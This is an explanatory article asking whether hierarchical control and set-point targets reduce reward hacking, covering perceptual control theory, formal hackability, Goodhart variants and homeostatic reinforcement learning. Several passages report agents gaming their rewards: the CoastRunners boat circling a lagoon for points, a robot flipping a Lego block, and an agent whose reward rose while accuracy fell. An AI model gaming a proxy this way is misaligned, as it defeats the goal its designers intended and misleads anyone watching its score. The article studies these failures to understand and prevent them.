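# Hierarchical control and proxy gaming: whether layered goals help

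## What layered control and proxy gaming are

Layered control means building an agent (any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them) in levels. Each level sets targets for the level below it, and only the bottom level acts. Proxy gaming is a common failure in agents that learn from a score. Designers can rarely score the goal they care about directly, so they score a measurable substitute, called a proxy, and the agent finds ways to raise the proxy that fail to achieve the goal or harm it. Machine-learning researchers usually call this reward hacking. Some people hope that layered agents are less prone to it.

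A well-known case of proxy gaming comes from a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, but the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than is possible by completing the course.

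If the agent had been layered, an upper level would have chosen the next stretch of the course and a lower level would have steered the boat there. Whether the boat would still have ended up in the lagoon depends a good deal on where the upper level's targets come from and how it is rewarded for choosing them. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) ask more generally whether an agent's architecture can correct for a designer's false assumptions instead of gaming them.

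### The feedback loop

The simplest building block of layered control is the feedback loop, and a household thermostat contains one. The thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is its perception. The setting on the dial is the reference signal, the value that the loop tries to make its perception match. The difference between them is the error:

error = reference signal − perception

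The error drives the output, which here is heat. With the dial at 20 degrees and the room at 17, the error is 3 and the heater runs. As the room warms, the error shrinks, and at 20 degrees the heating stops. A basic thermostat switches the heater on and off, so the temperature swings a little around the target. A better one makes the heat proportional to the error, so the temperature swings less. Neither needs a forecast or a list of possible disturbances. If someone opens a window, the perceived temperature drops, the error grows and the heat comes on.

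The reference signal in this loop is a set point, a target to hold. With a set point of 20 degrees, a room at 23 is as far off as a room at 17, so the loop stops adding heat once the room is warm, unlike an agent that collects points. But the loop controls only its perception. If a lamp is next to the sensor, the thermostat will read 20 degrees, with an error of zero, while the far side of the room goes cold.

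A layered controller stacks such loops, so that the upper loop's output becomes the lower loop's reference signal. An upper loop could compare the month's heating spending with a budget and turn the dial down when spending runs high, without controlling the heater directly.

### Flat and layered learning agents

Nobody gave the CoastRunners agent a set point. It learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical score. At every time step the agent is in some state (the positions of the boat and the targets, say) and takes an action, such as steering left. The environment returns a reward, here the points, and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to states. The return is the total reward over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

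G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, and no level of return counts as enough.

The action with the highest immediate reward may not lead to the highest return, which is the reward accumulated over time. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives the example of a drone that serves users of a communication network. Hovering over a dense cluster of users gives the most reward at that moment, but the battery is low, and leaving to recharge may give more over the whole mission.

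A flat agent uses one policy, trained on one objective, to make a new decision at every step. A layered agent divides decisions between levels. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes the most widely used unit, the option, which is a reusable skill with its own policy, a condition for when it may start and a rule for when it ends. A higher-level policy picks an option, lets it run, and then picks another, so hundreds of small steps may be reduced to a handful of decisions. In an older design, feudal reinforcement learning, managers choose subgoals and workers act to reach them. The manager gives the worker a subgoal reward, also called a pseudo-reward, for reaching the subgoal, regardless of the reward from the overall task. For example, a robot's worker might receive a reward whenever the gripper holds an object, while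 the manager learns when grasping is worthwhile. The manager also needs a measure to learn from. At the highest level, this is the top-level measure, which the agent uses to judge its overall performance.

Klissarov and colleagues say layers help with exploring, tracing an outcome back to the decisions that caused it, reusing skills on new tasks, planning, and making behaviour easier for people to read. They do not list resistance to proxy gaming. The closest benefit they list is readability, since a person can follow and correct a goal like "reach the stairs" more easily than a stream of joint forces. The claim that layers reduce gaming therefore needs its own evidence.

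A fixed set of options may rule out the best policy for an agent's reward, which a flat agent can in principle represent. This is usually a drawback, but it can help when the best policy for the proxy is to circle a lagoon instead of racing. If the options cannot express circling, the agent cannot exploit the proxy that way. Options that the agent learns from the same points give no such assurance, because circling earns the most points.

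### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Take one environment, a set of policies that the agent might adopt, and two reward functions, a proxy and the true reward. Write P(π) for the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and T(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

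P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π)

A pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and unhackable otherwise. For the boat, the change is from finishing the course (π) to circling the lagoon (π′).

In a small example from Skalse and colleagues, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1.

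- If the proxy pays 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can never raise its pay by making the house worse.
- If the proxy pays for the attic alone, the pair is hackable. Cleaning just the attic beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen by the proxy (1 against 0) and loses by the true reward (1 against 2).

Getting the weights wrong can have the same effect as leaving rooms out. If the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy scores each at 1, the pair is still unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the pair becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen (2 against 1) but are worth less (2.5 against 3). Few designers would spot this difference by looking at the proxy.

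The definition is deliberately strict. It depends on which policies are in the set, and a theorem in the same paper shows that over all randomised policies, only trivial or equivalent pairs are unhackable. It is also symmetric, and a pair counts as hackable even when the only offending policy is a bizarre one that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking. They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies by hand and saw hacking in five of nine settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that knowing a pair is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy will do good or harm.

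Researchers use looser descriptions for what happens during training. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. They distinguish four ways this can happen, from simple selection of noise to manipulation by an agent with other aims. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, applies the same idea to language models, whose proxies come from human ratings, AI labels or programs that check answers. In the survey, hacking means that training keeps shifting probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy while the true reward gets worse.

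In proxy gaming, the reward and true performance typically rise together and then diverge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, describes an agent trained on a weighted sum of five scores: correctness, grounding, cost, redundancy and the validity of its actions. Around step 1302, the reward was still rising but accuracy had begun to fall. Correctness was one of the five scores, but each score added to the reward separately, so the agent could gain reward from the easier ones while its answers got worse. Anyone watching only the reward would have seen steady progress. Detecting gaming requires a true measure, which is an independent score of the intended goal that is not used in training.

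### Gaming and getting stuck

An agent may also do badly on the true measure because it has failed to learn. In a local optimum, where every small change of policy makes the return worse, an agent can repeat a poor routine indefinitely even though a much better one exists. From outside, this can look just like gaming, because in both cases the agent repeats a pointless loop and neglects the task.

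An agent is gaming if it earns more of the training reward than the intended behaviour would, and stuck if it earns less. The boat scored more by staying in the lagoon than it would have by finishing the course, so it was gaming. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) reports that flat agents in the Atari game *Kangaroo* fight enemies in a corner for about 14,600 points, while a guided agent reaches 131,842 on the same score. The paper treats this as reward hacking, but by the definition here those agents were stuck.

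The comparison has to use the return that the agent was trained on, including the discount. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its undiscounted value. An agent that ignores a large reward at the end of a long level may be stuck, or it may be doing very well on a return to which that reward adds almost nothing. In the second case, the discount is part of the faulty proxy.

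Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that training can stall near mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time, even when the reward is perfectly accurate. They study policy gradient, the main family of methods for training language models by reinforcement. In the simplest version of their model, the score that determines each output's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the output's advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose an agent gives a mediocre answer, worth 0.5, one time in ten, gives the best answer, worth 1, one time in a thousand, and otherwise earns nothing. The average reward is 0.051, and the mediocre answer's score grows about 47 times as fast as the best answer's. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward can speed up learning, even though it makes the reward less accurate.

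A stuck agent needs better exploration or a reward that steers it away from its mediocre routine, while a gaming agent needs a better measure or less freedom to exploit the one it has. Layers are known to help exploration, so an experiment in which a layered agent escapes a dead end is not evidence that layers reduce gaming. They could even increase it, because an agent that explores better is more likely to find loopholes. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

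### Four properties under one word

"Hierarchical" is a loose term. Klissarov and colleagues apply it even to a single undivided network, if training produces extended skills somewhere inside it. A claim that hierarchical agents resist gaming could be based on any of four properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

The agent may hold a number at a target instead of maximising it. A thermostat does this with only one level of control. Holding removes the incentive to push the number ever higher, which is when proxies tend to stop tracking the real goal. But it doesn't fix a badly chosen number. If the boat is told to reach a good human score and then stop, the lagoon is still an easy way to get there.

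An agent can have goals at several levels. The five scores in *What Broke & Why* are not separate levels, because they were all added into one sum for one policy. Having several levels lets the agent judge a whole stretch of behaviour, which might expose a pointless loop. But if the top level is still measured by the game's points, a manager can learn to send its worker to the lagoon.

Each level may have its own reward, though some methods train every option on the single reward of the overall task. A worker rewarded for reaching the next buoy gains nothing from knocking over targets. But each level's reward is a new proxy. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. A manager might give a worker a similar subgoal, such as "get the red block up".

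Finally, people may write the subgoals. A designer who lists the checkpoints of a race in order has supplied most of what the points left out, and that could well keep the boat on course. The designer could also reward a flat agent for passing the same checkpoints in that order. If only the layered agent gets the list, the comparison measures the value of the list. People also choose subgoals badly, and a decomposition that does not fit the task can slow learning or lock in a worse policy.

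Each of the four could help or fail on its own, so each needs a separate test. An experiment that introduces them all together can show that a particular agent works, but not whether the layers contributed.

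## Building a hierarchy of reference signals

A designer who wants levels that set targets for one another has to start by building the loops, and the fullest plan for doing so comes from psychology. William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, described people and animals as stacks of feedback loops in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). His followers call this account perceptual control theory. Its central idea is that an organism varies its actions as needed to control what it perceives. A higher loop acts only by setting the reference signals of the loops below it, as the budget loop does when it turns a thermostat's dial.

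### A single loop

Take a car's cruise control with a reference of 20 metres per second. Let r be the reference and p the measured speed. The output o is the engine's effort, expressed as the speed it would produce on a level road. The disturbance d is whatever else changes the speed, so a hill that takes off 5 m/s gives d = −5. The gain G is the amount of output that the loop produces for each unit of error. Then

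o = G(r − p)

p = o + d

The output depends on the speed and the speed depends on the output, so the two equations have to hold together. Putting the first into the second gives p = G(r − p) + d, and collecting the terms in p gives the steady state:

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

With G = 50, r = 20 and d = −5, p is 995/51, or about 19.5. An engine with a fixed output of 20 would leave the car at 15. The loop has raised its output to about 24.5, although it has no sensor for the slope. The formula divides the disturbance by 1 + G, so the hill slows the car by about 0.1 m/s instead of 5. A higher gain would reduce both this effect and the other 0.4 m/s of shortfall, which occurs even on a level road because a loop of this kind produces no output without some error.

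High gain can make the loop unstable, though, when an agent senses and acts in turns. Suppose a program computes the output from the speed, then the speed from the output, and repeats. With a gain G of 50, an error of 1 causes a correction of about 50, which causes a correction of about 2,500 the other way. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) solves this by moving the output only part of the way towards its computed value at each step. A fraction of 1/(1 + G), here 1/51, reaches the steady state in one step. At twice that fraction, the loop oscillates for ever. The error also grows if the output pushes the perception away from the reference.

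The same paper reports experiments in which practised subjects held a handle and tried to keep a bar of light level with the centre of a screen while a computer pushed the bar up and down at random. They could sense the disturbance only by watching the bar. The bar typically strayed by about 2 percent of full scale, and the handle's movements mirrored the disturbance with a correlation that was usually above 0.99. Powers estimated a gain of at least 30, which leaves about 3 percent of a disturbance uncorrected. The correlation between the handle and the bar was usually below 0.1, so an experimenter looking for the stimulus behind the movements would probably have dismissed the bar, even though it was the only information the subjects had.

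### A second level

Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, explains the step to two levels with a soldier standing at attention. A sideways force of one kilogram should lift his arm to about 30 degrees from the vertical, but it moves only about one degree, so some loop is holding the arm's position. An officer then orders him to point at a passing helicopter. The arm still resists a brief push, but it swings slowly upward over several seconds as the helicopter approaches. A second loop, which controls the angle between the pointing arm and the line of sight, produces this movement by continually changing the position loop's reference, so the position loop doesn't resist it. (In some layered robots, by contrast, an upper layer overrides the lower one.) The arrangement depends on the position loop correcting a push before the pointing loop has time to react.

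A driver following another car needs the same two levels. The lower loop is the cruise control above. The upper loop perceives the gap and the speed of the car in front, and its reference is a gap of 20 m. It has one output:

speed reference = lead car's speed + 0.5 × (gap − 20)

The 0.5 is the upper loop's gain, measured per second. With the lead car at 20 m/s and a gap of 30 m, the speed reference becomes 25 m/s, and the lower loop opens the throttle. As the gap closes, the reference falls to 22.5 m/s at 25 m and 20 m/s at 20 m. The upper loop contains nothing about throttles or hills. If the road climbs and the lower loop falls short of the speed reference by half a metre per second, the gap settles at 21 m, where the reference is 20.5 m/s and the car matches the lead car's 20 m/s.

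Now suppose the gap is 20 m and the lead car brakes almost instantly from 20 to 15 m/s. The speed reference drops to 15 m/s, giving the lower loop an error of −5 m/s, so the car brakes without needing a programmed braking manoeuvre. Slowing at 5 m/s², it reaches 15 m/s after one second, when the gap has shrunk to 17.5 m. The speed reference is then 13.75 m/s, so the car slows a little further until the gap reopens to 20 m and its speed returns to 15 m/s.

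This works because the upper loop perceives both the gap and the lead car's speed. If the formula used a constant 20 m/s in place of the lead car's speed, the driver would go by the gap alone and would match a lead car at 15 m/s only when the gap was down to 10 m. If the lead car stopped, the formula would call for a gap of minus 20 m, which means a crash. Even when the loop perceives both, a reference gap of 20 m can be too short. If both cars brake equally hard from 20 m/s to a standstill and the follower starts one second late, it uses up the whole gap. A third loop could lengthen the gap reference at higher speeds, but that loop would need a reference of its own.

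More loops also mean more chances of conflict. In a 1960 paper reprinted in the collection, Powers and two colleagues consider two upper loops that need incompatible settings from the same lower loop. A loop for punctuality might need 30 m/s while the gap loop needs 20. The lower loop then holds some speed in between, which satisfies neither, and each upper loop responds to its remaining error by increasing its output, until both are at or near their limits. From outside, the car seems to be controlling its speed very well. The paper concludes that the conflict is one level above the behaviour that seems stuck.

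Watching a layered agent succeed doesn't show which quantity it controls. A driver who keeps 20 m behind a car 1.8 m wide might be controlling the gap or how wide the car looks. Behind a lorry 2.5 m wide, a driver controlling the gap would still keep 20 m back, but one controlling apparent width would keep about 28 m back. Powers generalized this idea as the test for the controlled quantity. The investigator guesses which quantity the system controls, disturbs that quantity, and compares the change with what physics predicts if nothing opposes the disturbance. A much smaller change suggests control. Blocking the system's view of the quantity should then end the control. In one of his experiments, the screen showed four bars that all moved with the handle, and subjects chose one to hold steady. Covering the chosen bar with cardboard ended the control, and covering the others had no effect.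 An evaluator could use the same procedure to find out whether an agent is tracking a goal or only a proxy that has so far moved with it.

### Nine levels

Powers believed that the same arrangement extends from muscles up to ideals. His book proposes nine levels of perception, each of which sets reference signals for the level below.

| Level | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intensity | Effort in one muscle |
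| 2 | Sensation | The taste of lemonade, from sugar and acid together |
| 3 | Configuration | A posture, or the position of a hand |
| 4 | Transition | A sung note that rises at a steady rate |
| 5 | Sequence | Walking |
| 6 | Relationship | One thing inside or behind another |
| 7 | Program | A list of steps with choice points |
| 8 | Principle | Honesty |
| 9 | System concept | A government, or physics as a discipline |

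Support for the levels weakens towards the top. At the fourth level, Powers warned that brain experiments were helping him less and that he would rely more on plausible definitions. Lindsay (1974), in *Behaving Man*, a review for the journal *Science*, found the arguments for the first five levels compelling but thought credibility dropped sharply at about the sixth. Lindsay noted that by the eighth level the book no longer mentions neural signals or comparators, the parts that subtract perception from reference. Vaniver (2015), in *Behavior*, a sympathetic review on the forum LessWrong, also expected little dispute about the first five, and found the top four vague and short of evidence. The number of levels has also changed. The 1960 paper had six, and Vaniver believed that later work had closer to eleven.

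The upper levels are hard to confirm with the test for the controlled quantity because the test requires calculating how far a disturbance would move a quantity if nothing opposed it. An experimenter can do this for a push on an arm, but nobody has a formula for how far an event would shift a person's honesty. A designer therefore has good reason to borrow the way one loop sets another's reference, but little reason to copy the list of nine levels.

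### Reorganisation

Each reference in the hierarchy comes from the level above, but the top level has nothing above it. As Vaniver points out, its references have to come from something other than another loop of the same kind. Powers's answer involves the process by which the hierarchy learns, which he called reorganisation.

Reorganisation starts from a few built-in variables, such as blood glucose, whose reference levels are inherited. If one of them stays away from its reference level, random changes begin in the hierarchy, such as stronger or weaker connections in its loops. The changes stop when the resulting behaviour brings the variable back, and the organism keeps whatever arrangement is then in place. Powers (2003), in *E-coli reorganization principle*, contrasts this with reinforcement, in which a good outcome makes the behaviour before it more likely.

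For about twenty years, Powers had no good answer to the objection that random change seems too slow. He found one in the bacterium *E. coli*, which can't steer. It swims in a straight line and occasionally tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It delays the next tumble when the concentration of food is rising and tumbles sooner when it is falling, so it spends most of its time swimming towards food. Reorganisation can work similarly. Each connection strength drifts at its own rate while the error falls, and when the error rises, the system picks new rates at random. In *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back* (2009), Powers reports that this was 50 to 70 times as efficient as random jumps in one two-dimensional model.

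He also describes a simulated arm with 14 joint angles and 14 loops. At the start every loop affected every joint, so there were 196 connection strengths to adjust. By the end most of the cross-connections had disappeared, and each loop controlled its own joint without disturbing the rest. This worked when the total error of all 14 loops drove the changes, and it worked slightly faster when each loop changed in response to its own error.

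In the book's original design, the built-in variables belong to a reorganising system beside the learned hierarchy. They are the organism's real top-level measure, even though they are outside that hierarchy. A person's principles and system concepts occupy its highest levels, but they last only as long as the behaviour they lead to keeps the built-in variables near their references. Someone judging a layered agent should therefore look beyond its highest loop and examine the quantity that determines whether the arrangement of loops stays or changes.

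That quantity can also be a poor proxy. Suppose a designer lets the following car reorganise its gap reference, and makes near misses per hour the only built-in variable, with a reference of zero. A gap of 25 m might end the near misses, but so might one of 300 m, which would make the car a nuisance on any busy road. The search ends at whichever gap it reaches first. A target of zero gives the car no reason to widen the gap from 300 m to 3,000 m, which is a benefit of held targets in general, but it also gives the car no reason to shorten it to 25 m.

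In a 2013 email printed with the 2009 essay, Powers wondered whether the reorganiser might simply be a separate system that reduces error signals, whatever they stand for. Letting errors drive learning carries a further risk, because an agent can reduce an error by changing its perception of the world instead of the world itself. The arm simulation ruled this out by adjusting only the loops' outputs. If a loop could also use its own error to adjust its input, it could settle on a reading that always equals the reference. An outside variable that the loop cannot alter would guard against this, provided the designer has chosen it well. Powers later preferred to let each loop learn from its own error, which gives up some of this protection.

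Lindsay thought the account of learning was the weakest part of the book. He asked how many ways there are to arrange a hundred billion neurons into nine levels of feedback, and what share of those would work. The bacterium's method is a partial answer. Powers used it to solve sets of simultaneous equations and found it respectably fast with as many as 50 variables, though it slowed as the number grew. He accepted that it would fail under some conditions and did not know its practical limits. Both 50 variables and the arm's 196 are far fewer than the connections in a brain or a large neural network.

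### An untrained controller on two Atari games

Lindsay also wanted to see a walking robot built to Powers's blueprint before he would accept that the blueprint was sufficient. In *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games Using the Same Perceptual Control*, Gulrez and Mansell (2021) built a more modest system, a controller that uses the same four levels to play both Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and Pong, a simple form of table tennis.

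The top loop perceives the distance between paddle and ball, and its reference is zero. Its error sets the reference for the paddle's direction. The direction error sets the reference for the paddle's position, and the position error sets the reference for pressing the left or right button. That last loop's error determines how often the controller presses the button. Standard image software finds the ball and the paddle in each frame. Gulrez and Mansell set every gain to 1 to avoid assuming anything about the best values, and the controller had no training. They ran 500 episodes and compared its best scores with published figures for reinforcement learning agents.

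| Player | Training frames | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human world record | – | 864 | 21 |
| Perceptual controller | 0 | 862 | 18 |
| RADAR | 200 million | over 600 | 21 |
| DQN | 10 million | 401 | 21 |
| DreamerV2 | 200 million | 312 | 21 |
| DBA3C | 100 million | 301 | 21 |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 120 | 21 |
| IQN | 200 million | 79 | 21 |
| SimPLe | 4 million | 16.4 | 5.2 |
| Random play | – | 2 | −20 |

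The 862 is the best of many runs, while published scores for learning agents are usually averages. The paper reports that the controller averaged above 400 in Breakout, which is about level with DQN, and typically won by 5 or 6 points in Pong. The 18 in Pong comes from a setting that skips frames. Without skipping, the controller won every game with the maximum of 21.

These are good results for a program that never practised, and they show that a short stack of loops can be competent at a fast task. They don't show that it resists gaming, because the controller wasn't learning from any score and so had none to exploit. People had also worked out in advance that keeping the paddle under the ball is most of what these games require, and had supplied it as the top reference, whereas a learning agent has to discover that from pixels and points. Gulrez and Mansell also didn't test a flat rule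 with the same information, such as "press left when the ball is to the left", which might have done nearly as well.

In Breakout, the distance between paddle and ball was an excellent proxy for winning until the end of the game. Play sometimes got stuck in one position, in Breakout usually when only one or two bricks were left. The paddle can meet the ball every time while the ball keeps missing the last brick. The top loop then has almost no error to correct, even though the score has stopped rising. Gulrez and Mansell added noise to the controller to break the deadlock, but in Breakout the controller usually lost a life as a result.

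### Critics and defenders

Perceptual control theory has never become mainstream psychology. In *Perceptual Control Theory*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, Spiracular, Vladimir_Nesov and Ruby call the theory's validity unclear. They object that it hardly narrows down what a mind could be like, and cite critics who suspect that some of its successes come from fitting parameters. They also report complaints that it doesn't properly explain how a brain stores information.

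Even so, the theory has had serious defenders. Marken's book *The Study of Living Control Systems* argues for it as a research programme that starts by identifying the variable under control in any behaviour. Lindsay himself wrote in 2015 that, at the time of his review, he had felt Powers's work was misunderstood and undervalued.

The defenders have a fair reply to the objection about parameter fitting. In one of his tracking experiments, Powers changed the link between handle and bar so that the same hand movement had up to three times as much effect at the edges of the screen as at the centre. The loop equations use only the known link and disturbance to predict exactly how the hand should compensate, with no fitted parameters. Subjects followed the predicted curve closely, and most did not notice the change. The Atari controller does not use fitted gains either, since every gain is set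 to 1, although its builders chose its structure by hand.

The same experiment supports a different criticism, that the tracking results are strong evidence that people control the bar but weak evidence about how many levels they use to do it. Powers found that a simulated subject behaved the same way whether he gave it a linear or a nonlinear response, and that a three-level model was indistinguishable from a real person except in its first move. This is because the behaviour of a high-gain loop depends on the disturbance and the environment, and hardly at all on the loop's internal design.

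## Choosing between targets to hold and quantities to maximise

People who expect control loops to resist gaming usually point out that a loop stops correcting once its error is zero. Roland Pihlakas, who designs safety tests for AI systems, makes this argument in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. An agent that maximises paperclips always has a reason to make more, while one with a target of 100 can stop when it has 100. Homeostasis is the biological term for keeping a quantity, such as body temperature or blood sugar, near a set level.

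The benefit comes from the set point, which even a single-level thermostat has. A controller with several levels may still keep pushing for more if its top level maximises a score. Suppose a delivery van's cruise control takes its target speed from a higher level that earns a point per parcel. The cruise control holds whatever speed it is given, but the higher level scores more by raising the target to 25 m/s, then 30, then whatever the engine can manage. The van as a whole behaves like a maximiser, even though the cruise control's error stays close to zero for most of the journey.

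### A thousand actions

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 actions and sees only a proxy score for each. For 990 of them, the true value V is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is V plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The other ten are corrupted, with a true value of −5 and a proxy of +5.

A maximiser takes the action with the highest proxy. The highest-scoring of the 990 ordinary actions typically has a proxy of about 3.4, and the chance that any of them beats 5 is less than one in a thousand. The maximiser therefore almost always takes a corrupted action and gets −5.

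Now let the agent hold the proxy at 1.5, by taking whichever action scores closest to that. Ordinary actions are plentiful around 1.5, so it will almost certainly find one within a few hundredths. The expected true value is

E[V | proxy = 1.5] = 1.5 / (1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.4

This is slightly below 1.5 because noise raised some of the actions to that score. If the designer sets the target at 5 instead, the agent takes a corrupted action and gets −5 again. The same happens with any target above roughly 4.2, halfway between the best ordinary score and the corrupted ones.

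A designer who is confident in the proxy gives up a lot by holding it at a modest set point. If there were no corrupted actions, the maximiser would get about 3.1, more than twice as much as the agent that holds 1.5.

Adding layers doesn't change these results. Suppose the actions are divided among 50 workers, 20 each, and a manager chooses the highest-scoring action from the workers' top picks. The manager still chooses a corrupted action, as the flat maximiser did, because the highest of the workers' best scores is the highest score overall. Having workers hold targets doesn't help either if a manager chooses the targets to maximise the proxy, because it will choose a target of 5.

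### When more optimisation does harm

The example works because its errors are rare, huge and attached to terrible actions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study more generally which kinds of error make optimisation harmful. They write the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

Optimising then means discarding every option whose M is below some cut-off m, and raising the cut-off means optimising harder. They ask whether a higher M still goes with a higher G among the options that remain. If the correlation has fallen to zero, further optimisation is useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. If the correlation is negative, further optimisation is harmful, which they call the strong form.

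The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability falls as errors get larger. An option with goal value g passes the cut-off m only if its error is at least m − g, so a worse option needs a larger error. The tail matters because it determines how far the error tends to exceed that minimum.

- With normally distributed errors, the excess shrinks as the minimum rises. Bad options barely clear the cut-off and good ones clear it by more, so M remains informative. The correlation does fade, but extremely slowly.
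- With exponentially distributed errors, the average excess is the same whatever the minimum. Good and bad options clear the cut-off by the same amount, and the correlation is zero.
- With power-law errors, where very large errors are much more common, the excess grows in proportion to the minimum. The worst options that get through overshoot the most, so the correlation turns negative.

In the power-law case, for example, suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1, the cut-off is 5, and the probability density of an error of size x falls as x to the power −3.5. Among the options that pass the cut-off, the average M is 8.3 for those with a goal of 0 and 7.7 for those with a goal of 1. As the cut-off rises, the average goal of the options that pass first improves and then falls back to what a random choice would give. A heavy-tailed error does not cause this fall if the goal's tail is heavier than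 the error's, because a very high M is then more likely to come from a high goal value than from a large error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when the tail is heavy. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting much less than the top half may be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few real proxies come near.

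These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case without that assumption in which harder optimisation drives the expected value of the goal down without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal. This happens because the error's tails are heaviest for the worst options. The ten corrupted actions are a crude version of this case.

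Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. When both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising even as the correlation fades, which they call the benign form. They also study an exponentially distributed goal with a power-law error that tends to be large when the goal is small. In that case the expected goal falls to zero, and faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a designer can't rank proxies by the tails of their errors alone.

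Ordinary testing may not reveal the danger either. If a designer checks 50 of the 1,000 actions at random, there is a 60 percent chance that none is corrupted, in which case the correlation between proxy and true value will appear to be 0.96. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a proxy turns harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation.

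A set point is one such limit, and choosing it raises the same difficulty, since nobody can prove that 1.5 is low enough. A designer can at least keep the target within the range of scores that people have checked. Of 50 ordinary actions, about four would score above 1.5 and almost certainly none would score near 5. Good actions therefore probably outnumber bad ones near the target, though this doesn't guarantee safety. If the ten corrupted actions had proxies spread evenly between −5 and 5, the agent that holds 1.5 would take one of them less than 1 percent of the time, while the maximiser would still do so about 80 percent of the time.

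### Rewards built from set points

An agent can also hold a target without a thermostat's kind of feedback loop. A reinforcement learning agent, which maximises its return, will do so if the reward has the right shape. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out such a reward to explain how animals learn to eat, drink and keep warm. They describe the body's internal state H as a list of quantities hᵢ, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point hᵢ*. The drive D measures how far the state is from the set points:

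D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how strongly large deviations count. If an outcome such as a meal changes the state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal is 10 units short of water, and n and m are both 1, so the drive equals the distance from the target. If the animal drinks 6 units, the distance falls from 10 to 4 and the reward is 6. If it drinks 15, it overshoots by 5, so the distance falls from 10 to 5 and the reward is 5. If it drinks 25, it overshoots by 15, so the distance rises from 10 to 15 and the reward is −5.

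With larger constants, such as n = 4 and m = 2, an urgent need sharply reduces the reward for meeting a minor one. An animal that is 3 units short of food and otherwise fine gets a reward of 5 for eating one unit. If it is also 10 units short of water, it gets only 0.3 for the same food. An agent with this reward can't make up for thirst by eating, whereas an agent trained on a plain sum of scores can offset a low score on one thing with a high score on another.

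Keramati and Gutkin prove that if the agent discounts future rewards, the policy that maximises reward also minimises the discounted distance from the set points. The reward also rules out a loop like the one in the boat race, because an animal can't increase its total discounted reward by making itself thirsty and then drinking. Moving 5 units away from the set point gives a reward of −5, and returning one step later gives a reward of 5, which is worth only 4.5 with a discount factor of 0.9. Without discounting, the two rewards would cancel out, even if the detour took the animal close to death.

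Digestion is slow, so the animal has to use taste and smell as proxies for a meal's effect, and the proof holds only if the resulting estimate is unbiased. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy, so an animal that goes by taste will keep seeking it without getting closer to its set point. In an older experiment that the paper models, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. The reward depended on the sensation of drinking, which is normally a good proxy for getting water.

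Keramati and Gutkin also simulated overeating by adding a fixed bonus for very tasty food. The simulated animal started 50 units below its set point, ate past it and settled above it, because the bonus outweighed the penalty for a small excess. Suppose the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, each bite adds one unit, and the bonus is 5. Going from one unit over to two raises the drive by 3, so the bite is still worth taking. The next bite raises it by 5, which cancels the bonus. A designer who adds a small bonus for speed to a set-point reward could shift the level that the agent holds in the same way.

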